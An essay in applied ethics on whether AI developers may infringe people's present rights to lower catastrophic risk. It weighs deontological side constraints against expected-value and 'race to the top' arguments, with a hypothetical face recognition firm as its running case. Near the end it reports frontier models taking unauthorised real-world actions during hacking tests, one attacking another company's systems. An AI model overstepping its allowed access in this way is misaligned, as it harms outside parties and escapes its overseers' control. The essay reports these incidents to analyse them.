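# May AI developers violate people's rights today to lower the risk of catastrophe?

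## What is being traded, by whom, and the terms of the dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today contribute to wrongful arrests, discrimination in hiring and lending, and losses of privacy. Some AI companies warn that more advanced systems could kill very many people or end humanity, and say that their own work makes this less likely. The dispute is about whether a company may infringe the rights of people living now in exchange for a lower chance of catastrophe. This is a question in applied ethics, a version of the old problem of whether good results can justify wronging someone, and the law has doctrines for similar cases. AI complicates the problem because the good result is a small change in a probability that nobody can measure directly, and because the company offering it may be helping to create the danger.

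A hypothetical firm sells face recognition software to police forces. The software compares a photograph from a crime scene with a database and returns likely matches, some of them wrong. The firm knows from past years that about ten people will go to jail in the coming year because officers trusted a wrong match, but it cannot know which ten. A real man, Robert Williams, spent 30 hours in a Detroit jail after a false match, the first known case of its kind according to Masters of Scale's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*. The hypothetical firm also uses its sales revenue to fund a research group that works on keeping advanced AI under human control, and it uses its standing with governments to argue for safety rules. Its executives estimate that the research and lobbying together lower the probability of human extinction by one in a million. The firm's figures are invented, and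 it is simpler than any real company.

### The terms

A *right* is a claim that one person holds against others, who owe it to them to do something or not to do it. Williams, for example, had a right that the police not jail him without good grounds. A *constraint* is a moral rule against treating someone in a certain way, even when breaking it would produce a better outcome or fewer breaches of the same rule. If there is a constraint against jailing innocent people, a sheriff may not jail one even to stop a colleague from jailing five.

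Someone *infringes* a right by doing what it forbids, and *violates* it if they do so without adequate justification. An ambulance driver who crosses a private field to reach a dying man infringes the farmer's right but, on most views, does not violate it. Strictly, nobody may violate a right, because a violation is unjustified by definition. The dispute is over whether a *safety gain*, meaning a reduction in catastrophic risk that someone attributes to the developer's conduct, can justify infringing one.

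The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If eight billion people are alive, cutting the chance that all of them die by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. By this measure, the firm should carry on despite ten wrongful arrests a year, and the expected benefit grows enormously once the sum includes people not yet born. Müller and Spielkamp object in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that once existential risk enters the calculation, any concern with present consequences looks trivial, however speculative the probability.

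Many people hold that *doing* harm is harder to justify than *allowing* it. Someone who pushes a child into a pond does harm, while a passer-by who watches the child drown allows it. In the example, the firm is the *developer*, which builds or sells the system. The police force stands between the firm and the harm as the *deployer*, which uses the system on people and makes the arrest.

### Three links between a present harm and a safety gain

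Safety work can depend on a harm. For example, a developer copies people's posts and photographs into a training set without their consent, and its safety researchers then study the resulting model. Without the data, they would not have that model to study.

A harm can also be a by-product of whatever funds the work. In the example, the firm's software sales fund its research group, but they also lead to arrests when the software makes a wrong match. The firm gains nothing from these errors and would gladly sell software that made none. The argument that laboratories must sell products to do safety research at the frontier relies on the same link between sales and research.

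People may also leave a harm unrepaired because their money and attention go to preventing catastrophe. A foundation that funds research on rogue AI and turns down a legal aid group for people like Williams hasn't jailed anyone. It allows harm, whereas a developer that takes data or sells faulty software does harm. A constraint against jailing the innocent therefore doesn't directly apply to the foundation, and someone who objects to its choice needs a different argument, about fair shares or about who has the more urgent claim. A company that injures people and then spends on safety research what it could have paid them in compensation has done harm, but it did so earlier, when it took the data or sold the product.

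Real companies seldom match the example. Most sellers of police face recognition do no work on catastrophic risk, so there is no safety gain to weigh against the arrests, and the trade is hypothetical. The laboratories that talk most about catastrophe, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly cause other kinds of present harm, such as using personal data for training. The trade can be real in their case, because the data go into the models and the revenue pays for safety researchers. Amazon partly connects the two groups, since it sells Rekognition, a face recognition service, and has invested in Anthropic. But it announced a moratorium on police use of Rekognition in 2020, and there is no public evidence that revenue from Rekognition funds Anthropic's safety research.

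The people such a trade would harm are rarely the ones who choose it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to mass-casualty weapons, anonymously over three rounds. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers call this mismatch a form of moral hazard.

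### AI ethics against AI safety

Most of the public argument has been about neglect, and it has been between two research communities. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) writes that AI ethics deals mainly with risks from present systems, such as bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy, while AI safety deals mainly with what happens if AI becomes capable enough to take control from humans. In a November 2022 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety, said that the two communities "despise each other".

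The dispute reached the newspapers in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, which more than 31,000 people signed, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It cited, among other research, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft". Margaret Mitchell, one of the group, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*): "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some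 of us don't have."

Both sides wanted some of the same rules. The letter's drafters asked for watermarks on synthetic media and for liability when AI causes harm. Gebru and her colleagues had also proposed watermarking and wanted builders to be accountable for their products' outputs. The two sides differed over where the danger comes from. Gebru and her co-authors wrote that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They were accusing those people and corporations of doing harm, which goes further than the complaint about attention that most reporters took from their statement.

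In May 2023 the heads of several leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics could now point out that the companies warning about AI were also selling it. That summer, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that the real threats were wrongful arrests and surveillance (*AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*).

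The fullest short statement of the case is *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Buolamwini, 2023), an excerpt from Joy Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* that MIT Technology Review published in October. Buolamwini is a computer scientist whose earlier "Gender Shades" research exposed bias in commercial face-analysis products. She points out that an AI system can endanger lives without being superintelligent, through a false match or a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian. She borrows the sociologist Johan Galtung's term "structural violence" for institutions that keep people from meeting basic needs, and coins "excoded" for people whom an algorithm shuts out of a job, a loan, a home or an organ transplant. She argues that ranking hypothetical harms higher diverts money and legislative attention from harms that already exist. She does not oppose work against lethal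 AI, and she supports a ban on autonomous weapons.

Buolamwini's claim that existing systems are "more dangerous" because they are real would not persuade anyone who reasons by expected value, since a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a certain smaller one. The claim is stronger if it is about standing, because the people whom AI has already harmed have a complaint now, against someone in particular. Another of her points applies more directly to the face recognition firm. She writes that companies that say they fear extinction could prove it by not releasing the tools they think could cause it. If holding a product back would both lower the danger and spare its present victims, there is no trade-off between the two. The executives therefore have to show that selling the product lowers the risk.

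In *AI and the falling sky*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) connected the dispute to rights. They criticized longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They warned that it can license "sacrificing present people's rights and interests" to prevent a predicted extinction, which is a more serious charge than neglect. They still wanted catastrophic risk taken seriously alongside other concerns.

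Häggström, writing from the safety side, found the hostility lopsided, with calls for the other camp to step back coming overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He also thought the rest of the dispute depends on whether the existential risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had dismissed it as a "ghost story", and Häggström conceded that if she was right, there was a strong case for moving resources elsewhere. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) also traced much of the conflict to different estimates of how likely uncontrollable AI is, but they found a difference of values as well. Work on catastrophe tends to express a utilitarian concern for the greatest number, while work on present harms gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Better forecasts could narrow the disagreement about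 probability, but not the one about whose claims should come first.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

This is an empirical question, and Häggström explains why the answer could go either way. If the total attention paid to AI's effects is fixed, any attention safety gains is taken from ethics. If alarm about catastrophe increases the total, ethics may gain as well. He cites an early review by Grunewald, who found that AI ethics drew more attention and resources during the rest of 2023, after the open letters, though too much else happened that year to identify the cause.

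*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. They rated what AI could cause in the first experiment, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter in the second, and all three in the third. Reading about existential risks strengthened participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. People in every group thought these harms were more likely than catastrophe.

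In the second experiment, however, readers of the existential items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, an effect on the edge of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.051). The effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents that is consistent with the overall findings. Concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

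These studies measure what individuals think shortly after reading something. Critics such as Buolamwini complain about legislatures and funders, and the evidence about those is thin. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. Müller and Spielkamp report that one funder, Open Philanthropy, has directed $336 million to AI safety research, but one side's total doesn't show that the other side lost anything. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps and disputes each of them. For example, it answers the claim that talk of doom drives investment with a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT drew the investment and the worry followed.

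Even a decisive answer would settle only whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present victims. If it drew none away, ten people would still go to jail because of the firm's software.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) try to remove the division. They argue that the field should cover any project aimed at reducing harm from AI, with bias and privacy belonging as much as terrorism or rogue systems, and that each project should compete on its merits. This would improve cooperation, but it also puts a wrongful arrest and a reduction in extinction risk on a single scale of harm, which believers in constraints reject.

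Campaigners have gone further than the academics. In March 2026 a coalition of unions, faith groups, conservative media figures and safety organisations issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It calls for superintelligence to be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. It also demands rights over personal data and legal liability for developers and deployers. Whittaker signed it, three years after the "ghost story" remark, as did the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations to warn of extinction. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 72% thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. A campaign's own poll deserves some caution, but these figures suggest that many voters hold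 both concerns.

The older dispute continues nonetheless. In September, Lennard (2026) restated the 2023 complaint in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, citing data centres and military AI. A few weeks later, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru called claims of existential risk overblown and accused executives of lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing law. Many specialists disagree with her about the risk. The panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at about 21% if developers and governments carry on as they are, although "catastrophe" there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Gebru can condemn the face recognition firm without a theory of rights,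 because on her view its safety gain does not exist. People who accept the gain but still think the firm must stop need such a theory.

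## The view that present rights may not be traded for lower risk

Suppose the face recognition firm's sales lead to ten wrongful arrests a year but, as its executives claim, cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. Suppose too that the firm, as well as the police, wrongs the people who are jailed. *Deontology* is a family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results. Many deontologists would tell the firm to stop, even if they take the risk of extinction seriously, because they deny that lowering it entitles anyone to jail an innocent person.

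### Side constraints and separate persons

The best-known statement of this view is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick argues that a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimize rights violations weighted by seriousness, gives rights the wrong role. On that view, an official should punish an innocent man whenever doing so would calm a mob about to kill people and burn part of a town. Nozick proposes instead that rights are *side constraints*, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. An agent rules out acts that would violate someone's rights, then chooses whichever remaining act best serves the goal.

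The firm may therefore make preventing extinction its goal. It may lobby governments, hire researchers and raise money in any way that wrongs nobody, which rules out raising money from a product that it knows will put innocent people in jail. Nozick meant the limits to cover organisations too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes his book's opening claim that there are things "no person or group may do" to individuals.

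Nozick believes in side constraints because the people who make up a society are separate individuals, a fact philosophers call the *separateness of persons*. A dental patient accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the same person suffers and benefits. When a society imposes a loss on one member for a larger gain to the rest, one individual bears the loss and others enjoy the gain, and there is no larger person who is better off overall. The person who loses "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice," Nozick writes. Someone who takes this seriously can agree that five deaths are worse than one, while denying that a benefit to the five makes up for what anyone did to the one.

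Frances Kamm, another defender of constraints, argues in an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), published as *Frances Kamm*, that one measure of a person's worth is what morality permits others to do to them. If it were permissible to kill one person to save five others from murder, then everyone, including the five, would be someone whom others may use in that way. If it is wrong, everyone is to that extent *inviolable*, meaning that there are things nobody may do to them even for a greater good. People who are inviolable in this sense can still be murdered, and their inviolability is why the murderer wrongs them. Brand-Ballard, in *Intricate Ethics*, a review of Kamm's book of that name, sums up her position as the view that it is better to be "dead, but inviolable" than "alive, but violable".

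### Why the arrested man can reject the trade

One of the ten spends 30 hours in jail after a false match, as Robert Williams did. An executive tells him about the research that the firm's sales pay for. The arrest itself funded nothing, so the firm may have only harmed him as a side effect rather than used him. Either way, he can ask what he got in return. He is one of the eight billion people whom extinction would kill, so the research cut his own chance of dying that way by one in a million. Few people would agree to go to jail for so small a reduction, and nobody asked him whether he would.

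The executive might answer that everyone else on Earth gained as much, which adds up to 8,000 lives in expectation, but no one person receives that total. Portmore illustrates this with headaches in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*. Someone gives Juan a severe ten-minute headache to spare five other people a mild ten-minute headache each. Perhaps a mild headache lasting fifty minutes would be as bad as Juan's, but nobody was going to have one. Each of the five faced something much less bad than what Juan suffers. The arrested man can compare himself in the same way with each person who benefits from the research. Each of them gained a one-in-a-million chance of life, and he lost 30 hours of liberty. Another billion beneficiaries would increase the total without making any of these comparisons less favourable to him.

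A weakness of this answer is that it depends on shrinking each beneficiary's claim in proportion to its probability, to a millionth of a claim to be saved. Portmore holds that Juan could not reasonably refuse the headache if it saved several people from being killed, because each of them would have far more at stake than he does. Death is also far worse than 30 hours in jail, so without that discount the arrested man would not have the stronger complaint.

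The executive can then demand that the same discount apply to the risk of wrongful arrest. In a country of 330 million people, ten wrongful arrests a year give each resident about one chance in 33 million of being arrested. Suppose that in January, before anyone knows who the ten will be, the firm offers to lower each resident's risk of death by 33 times as much as it raises their risk of jail. Most people would accept. Even if errors fall more heavily on some groups, as Buolamwini's research on face analysis suggests they may, the odds could still favour almost everyone.

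This is the firm's best argument, and the separateness of persons alone doesn't defeat it. The arrested man can reply that he never accepted the offer, and Nozick requires people's actual consent, not a guess about what they would have agreed to. He can also point out that by December about ten people will have gone to jail, while the research will almost certainly have saved no one. The firm has a good case if it owes everyone a justification in advance, but it can say little to the people who actually suffer. Believers in constraints therefore have to show that those are the people to whom it owes a justification.

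### The paradox of deontology

Suppose a police force is certain to buy face recognition software. If one firm refuses to sell it, five careless competitors will share the contract, and each will cause one wrongful arrest. If the firm sells, it will keep the competitors out but cause the wrongful arrest of a sixth person. A constraint against causing wrongful arrests forbids the sale, even though the sale would lead to one such arrest instead of five. The same problem arises on a larger scale if another laboratory's recklessness would cause the catastrophe, since killing everyone would violate everyone's rights.

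Philosophers call this the *paradox of deontology*. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, finds a "distinct air of paradox" around any theory with such restrictions. If violations are bad, it seems irrational to refuse to commit one that would prevent five just like it. Scheffler considers the defence that the restrictions serve some higher maximising purpose. For instance, companies may misjudge when to make exceptions, so that a strict rule leads to fewer violations over the years. That would be a good reason to have the rule, but the rule would then protect the arrested man's right only as long as respecting it kept the total number of violations down.

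Most deontologists want rights to be more independent than that, and many say that the reasons behind constraints are *agent-relative*, which means they refer to the person who has them. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Deontology*, compare these reasons with the duties of parents. A father has a reason to look after his own children, and he should not neglect them to increase the total amount of parental care in the world. Similarly, each person has the aim of not killing anyone, which differs from a shared aim of minimizing killings. The firm and its competitors must each avoid causing wrongful arrests themselves, and it is rational for the firm to attend to its own conduct.

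In *The Paradox of Deontology*, Bruns (2021) thinks that the agent-relative reply solves only half of the problem. It explains how refusing can be rational, but not why the firm's concern with its own conduct should matter so much when five people face the same harm that it refuses to inflict on one. The executives seem to be keeping their own hands clean while other people suffer for it. Kamm told Voorhoeve that she gave up the agent-relative reply for a different reason. It seems wrong to kill one person even to disarm a bomb that you planted yourself, when all the deaths would be your own doing.

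Kamm therefore explains the constraint by the status of the victims. The five people whom the competitors harm are wronged, but they still have the status of people whom nobody may treat that way. If it were permissible to sacrifice one person to save five, all six would lose that status. Nagel (1995) combines the two replies in *Personal Rights and Public Space*, treating rights as agent-relative constraints that give everyone a status which no sum of benefits can outweigh. Kamm still thinks numbers matter. Voorhoeve suggests that rights might be like friendship, which nobody honours by dropping one friend to make two, but Kamm disagrees. If a rescuer can save either one person or five from having their rights violated, without mistreating anyone, she thinks he should save the five.

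Shelly Kagan objected that inviolability is only one mark of high status. Another is *saveability*, how much others may or must do to save a person. Every constraint that makes people more inviolable makes them less saveable, and eight billion people at risk of extinction might care more about being saved. Kamm answers that saveability shows a person's worth only when it measures what someone should do for that person alone. For example, a householder might give up a valuable jug to save a large enough pile of knick-knacks, even though none of them is precious. Voorhoeve objects that the number of knick-knacks it takes surely reveals something about the value of each. Kamm's reply relies on comparing people one at a time, as the arrested man did, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks that claims add up. She also admits that she can't yet articulate the conception of a person that the status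 rests on. Her account explains what constraints would reveal about people if constraints are real, but it doesn't establish that they are real.

### Chappell's argument

Richard Yetter Chappell, who rejects constraints, approaches the paradox by asking what everyone else should hope for. In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), he imagines five people, each about to murder a different victim. A sixth agent, Protagonist, may be able to stop all five murders by killing someone else. There are four possible outcomes.

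| Outcome | What Protagonist does | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one person, which stops the five murders | 1 |
| Failed Prevention | Kills one person to stop the five murders, but they happen anyway | 6 |
| Six Killings | Kills one person for no reason, and the five murders happen | 6 |

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Deontologists hold that Protagonist should not kill, and bystanders should prefer that people not act wrongly. Everyone should therefore prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
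2. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly preferable to Failed Prevention. Protagonist kills the same person in both, but in Failed Prevention five more people die. "Vastly" here means by a wider margin than one ordinary murder makes.
3. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings. The same six people die, and in Failed Prevention Protagonist at least meant well.
4. It follows from steps 1 to 3 that Five Killings is vastly preferable to Six Killings.
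5. But Five Killings and Six Killings differ by exactly one ordinary murder, so Five Killings is not vastly preferable. This contradicts step 4.

To see the conflict, suppose each ordinary murder adds one point of badness, so that Five Killings scores 5 and Six Killings scores 6. Failed Prevention scores at most 6. One Killing to Prevent Five must score more than one point lower than Failed Prevention, so it scores less than 5. But step 1 requires it to score more than 5.

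Kieran Setiya, whom Chappell quotes, had defended the preference in step 1. Setiya argued that once five people are in danger and only a wrongful killing could save them, "the damage has been done", and killing a sixth person makes things worse. Chappell replies that this would mean saving the five achieves little, which is hard to believe when they are still alive. *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021) criticizes Setiya's theory from the other direction, arguing that it fails to capture some features of constraints.

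A better reply is to give up the claim about bystanders. The sixth person's right determines what Protagonist may do to him, but not how a stranger should rank the outcomes. The stranger may hope for the fewest deaths, even though Protagonist must not kill. One commenter on Chappell's essay gives this reply, distinguishing how bad a situation is from how much wrongdoing it contains. One Killing to Prevent Five can then rank above Five Killings without contradiction.

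Chappell answers that constraints would then hardly matter, since everyone would hope that Protagonist commits murder. *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote* argues that people who hold this "quiet" form of deontology therefore have no reason to stop others from acting for the best, whether by voting or by influencing policy, and should step aside.

That is a real drawback, because a quiet deontologist who believed the firm's figures would have to hope that it kept selling. But people can hope for an outcome without permitting it. A patient can be glad of a new kidney and still think the surgeon had no right to take it from an unwilling donor. Unlike bystanders, judges and regulators owe the arrested man protection whatever outcome they privately prefer, though they also owe protection to everyone a catastrophe would kill.

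### When the alternative is extinction

*Absolutism* is the view that a constraint holds whatever is at stake. McNaughton and Rawling give as examples the traditional Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, and Kant's claim that it would be wrong to lie even to prevent a murder. An absolutist about wrongful arrest must forbid arresting one innocent man and jailing him for 30 hours, even if that would certainly prevent human extinction, which would kill him too.

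The separateness of persons does not support the absolutist here. Each of the others, considered individually, would lose far more than the man in the cell. The arrest would also save his own life, which gives him the overbalancing good that Nozick's victim lacks. His only remaining objection would be that nobody asked for his consent. Kamm's idea of status might still support the prohibition, but nobody would be left to have that status after an extinction.

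Many who believe in constraints do not go this far. In a footnote, Nozick leaves open whether people may violate side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Portmore mentions Bernard Williams's idea that some catastrophes may lie beyond morality, so that no act in them is either permissible or impermissible. Other deontologists hold that people may violate a constraint when enough is at stake. They can permit one arrest that would certainly save humanity and still forbid the firm's ten arrests, if a one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction counts for much less than certainly averting it.

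## The view that safety gains can justify present harm, and the case for commercial deployment

A *consequentialist*, someone who judges acts only by their results, would tell the face recognition firm to keep selling if its figures are right, because saving 8,000 lives in expectation outweighs the harm of the ten arrests.

### The expected-value argument

Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises and a conclusion.

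1. A company may choose whichever option has the highest expected value.
2. Selling its product causes some amount of present harm.
3. Catastrophe is less likely if the company sells the product than if it does not.
4. The expected value of this safety gain is greater than the present harm.
5. No other option does better, such as selling a more accurate product or raising the money elsewhere.
6. The company may therefore sell the product, even though people will suffer for it.

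Believers in constraints reject the first premise. The third premise compares two futures, so it already includes any danger the company adds. Suppose the firm's research and lobbying cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, but its success draws investors into advanced AI and raises the risk by two in a million. On balance, its sales then cause 8,000 deaths in expectation. But a laboratory whose own models might kill everyone can still satisfy the premise if the world would be in even more danger without it.

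The fifth premise has an awkward consequence. The firm could perhaps prevent eight of the ten arrests by paying trained examiners to check every match. But if the examiners cost 1% of the safety budget, and the safety gain shrinks by 1%, the firm gives up 80 lives in expectation to keep eight people out of jail, so by this reasoning it should not hire them. Taking the money from shareholders instead wouldn't help the eight, because research would be a better use for that money too. As long as more research keeps lowering the risk at anything like this rate, the premise implies that the firm should always fund research before protecting the people it harms.

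### What longtermists say about rights

This argument doesn't depend on longtermism, though critics often attribute it to longtermists. The 8,000 lives are those of people alive today, and the main philosophical defence of longtermism doesn't go as far as the first premise.

Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* distinguishes two claims in the work of the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. *Axiological longtermism* is the claim that, in a wide class of decisions, the best option is the one with the best prospects for the far future. *Deontic longtermism* is the claim that people ought to choose that option. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, because the best option may violate rights or demand too much of the person choosing.

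In a 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill tried to close this gap by arguing that when enough value is at stake, constraints and personal sacrifices tend to become insignificant. But their later paper, "The Case for Strong Longtermism", limits the duty to situations with no serious side constraints and comparatively small personal sacrifices. A donor choosing between charities is usually in such a situation, but a firm whose sales put innocent people in jail probably isn't, so the paper's argument doesn't justify continuing those sales.

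Mogensen thinks even the draft's principle is false, and uses an example from T. M. Scanlon to show why. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station, getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for everyone watching. Many people think the station should rescue him however large the audience is. Yet if the viewers' enjoyment can be added together, a large enough audience would make leaving him there the better outcome. On this view, what one ought to do can differ from what is best, however much value is at stake.

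The football example shows that a bigger total benefit isn't always enough to justify a harm. It doesn't show that ten arrests outweigh a real threat to humanity, because extinction is far worse than missing a football match. But Greaves and MacAskill themselves raised the possibility that a tiny chance of a great benefit counts as a trivial benefit, which would make the firm's offer more like the football match.

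80,000 Hours, the careers organisation MacAskill co-founded, has long given similar advice. It tells readers that taking a job that does serious direct harm is nearly always a mistake, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

Critics still treat the staff of AI companies as plain utilitarians. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) describes a large fraction of the people developing AI as leaning towards total utilitarianism, the theory that everyone should maximise the sum of wellbeing. The essay warns that such people might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful machines, but concedes that perhaps none of those it names would endorse that. Much of its evidence is their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Someone's friends and former employers are weak evidence of what that person thinks about rights.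 Even a thorough utilitarian at an AI company would have to defend the third premise, that the world is safer with the company's products on sale.

### The laboratories' version

In "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers need access to the largest models. Those models are expensive to train, and a company that sells them can use the revenue to train the next ones. A company at the frontier can also set an example for its rivals and speak to governments with authority.

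Anthropic reasons the same way in the constitution it wrote for its model Claude, which Lansing (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. The company calls its strategy "a calculated bet", reasoning that if others will build powerful AI anyway, the world is better off with "safety-focused labs at the frontier".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, restated the case twice in the autumn of 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) described a "middle way" between abstaining from AI and building it recklessly. Anthropic would show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and companies would compete on safety in a "race to the top". But Amodei had also concluded that this was no longer enough: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected the idea that AI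 carries fixed odds of disaster. He argued that the odds depend on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to.

The bet is a defence of building AI at all, so it can justify a present harm only if building AI requires that harm. A laboratory that could train an equally useful model without someone's private photographs cannot cite the bet to justify using them.

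Anthropic has a legal duty to weigh competing considerations in roughly this way. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for a stock market listing, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must therefore balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The people it affects include those whose data it took. The duty gives their interests some weight, but a right that works as a constraint would not be one of the things being balanced.

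### Does revenue pay for safety research?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter. It is harder to establish how much of this pays for research on catastrophic risk. Amodei describes the company's effort on AI risks as "a substantial fraction", which covers informing the public as well as research. That phrase is too vague to show how much an extra dollar of sales adds to safety.

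Anthropic's cash gives a rough idea of how much its next sale matters. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so its safety researchers don't depend on next month's customers. They may depend on investors who expect customers in later years, so research is still tied to sales, but less closely than in the example of the face recognition firm. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Most of that computing won't be for safety research, and it competes with safety research for the same money.

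Safety research can also be funded in other ways. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, runs LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to design AI that stays under human control. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in 2026, and LawZero doesn't have to sell anything to get the money. That sum is about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter, though a fairer comparison would be with what Anthropic spends on safety research. Public money might never match what the laboratories could spend, but it weakens the claim that safety research has to be funded by selling a product.

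### Does the research need a company at the frontier?

The best evidence for this premise is that critics partly accept it. Bengio grants that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than anyone outside. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model will deceive its users needs access to that model, and the company decides who gets access.

Companies choose to control access, though. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has investigated incidents at companies it does not own. If outside evaluators had the same access as employees, much safety research could go on without the researchers' employer selling anything. Someone would still have to build the model, so the premise is a stronger argument that frontier models must exist than that any particular careful company must make them.

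In September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align advanced systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026) reports both statements in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* and adds that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic see no inherent conflict between safety and capability. In their experience, more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when they don't.

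That summer, for example, models from both companies took unauthorised actions in the real world during tests of their hacking abilities, and OpenAI's attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The research may still have helped, since the models might have behaved worse without it, but the incidents show that models became dangerous before researchers had learned how to prevent such behaviour.

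### Race to the top, or just a race

A careful company's arrival could slow a race by setting a good example for rivals, or speed it up by adding another competitor. Anthropic's early conduct fits the first possibility. It had a version of Claude in 2022 but held it back until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had started the rush to release chatbots. But the delay did not prevent that rush, and Anthropic then joined it.

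Rivals have since adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's. *Two Anthropics* (2026) points out that this doesn't prove Anthropic caused the change, because the companies faced the same pressure from regulators. There is better evidence of influence from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, which has noted that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. After Anthropic turned some of its own safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, the institute warned that these companies might loosen theirs as well. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The institute largely agreed that a company acting alone could not solve the problem.

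Kaplan's defence is reasonable, but it weakens the original bet. The world gains from having a careful company at the frontier only if that company behaves differently from the one that would have taken its place. If it can be no more careful than its competitors allow, the difference shrinks. Mowshowitz similarly interprets the stock market filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

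Anthropic has made some sacrifices that a purely commercial company might have avoided. It refused to relax its restrictions on military use and ended up in a contract dispute and a court fight with the US government. Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents. But around the same time, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

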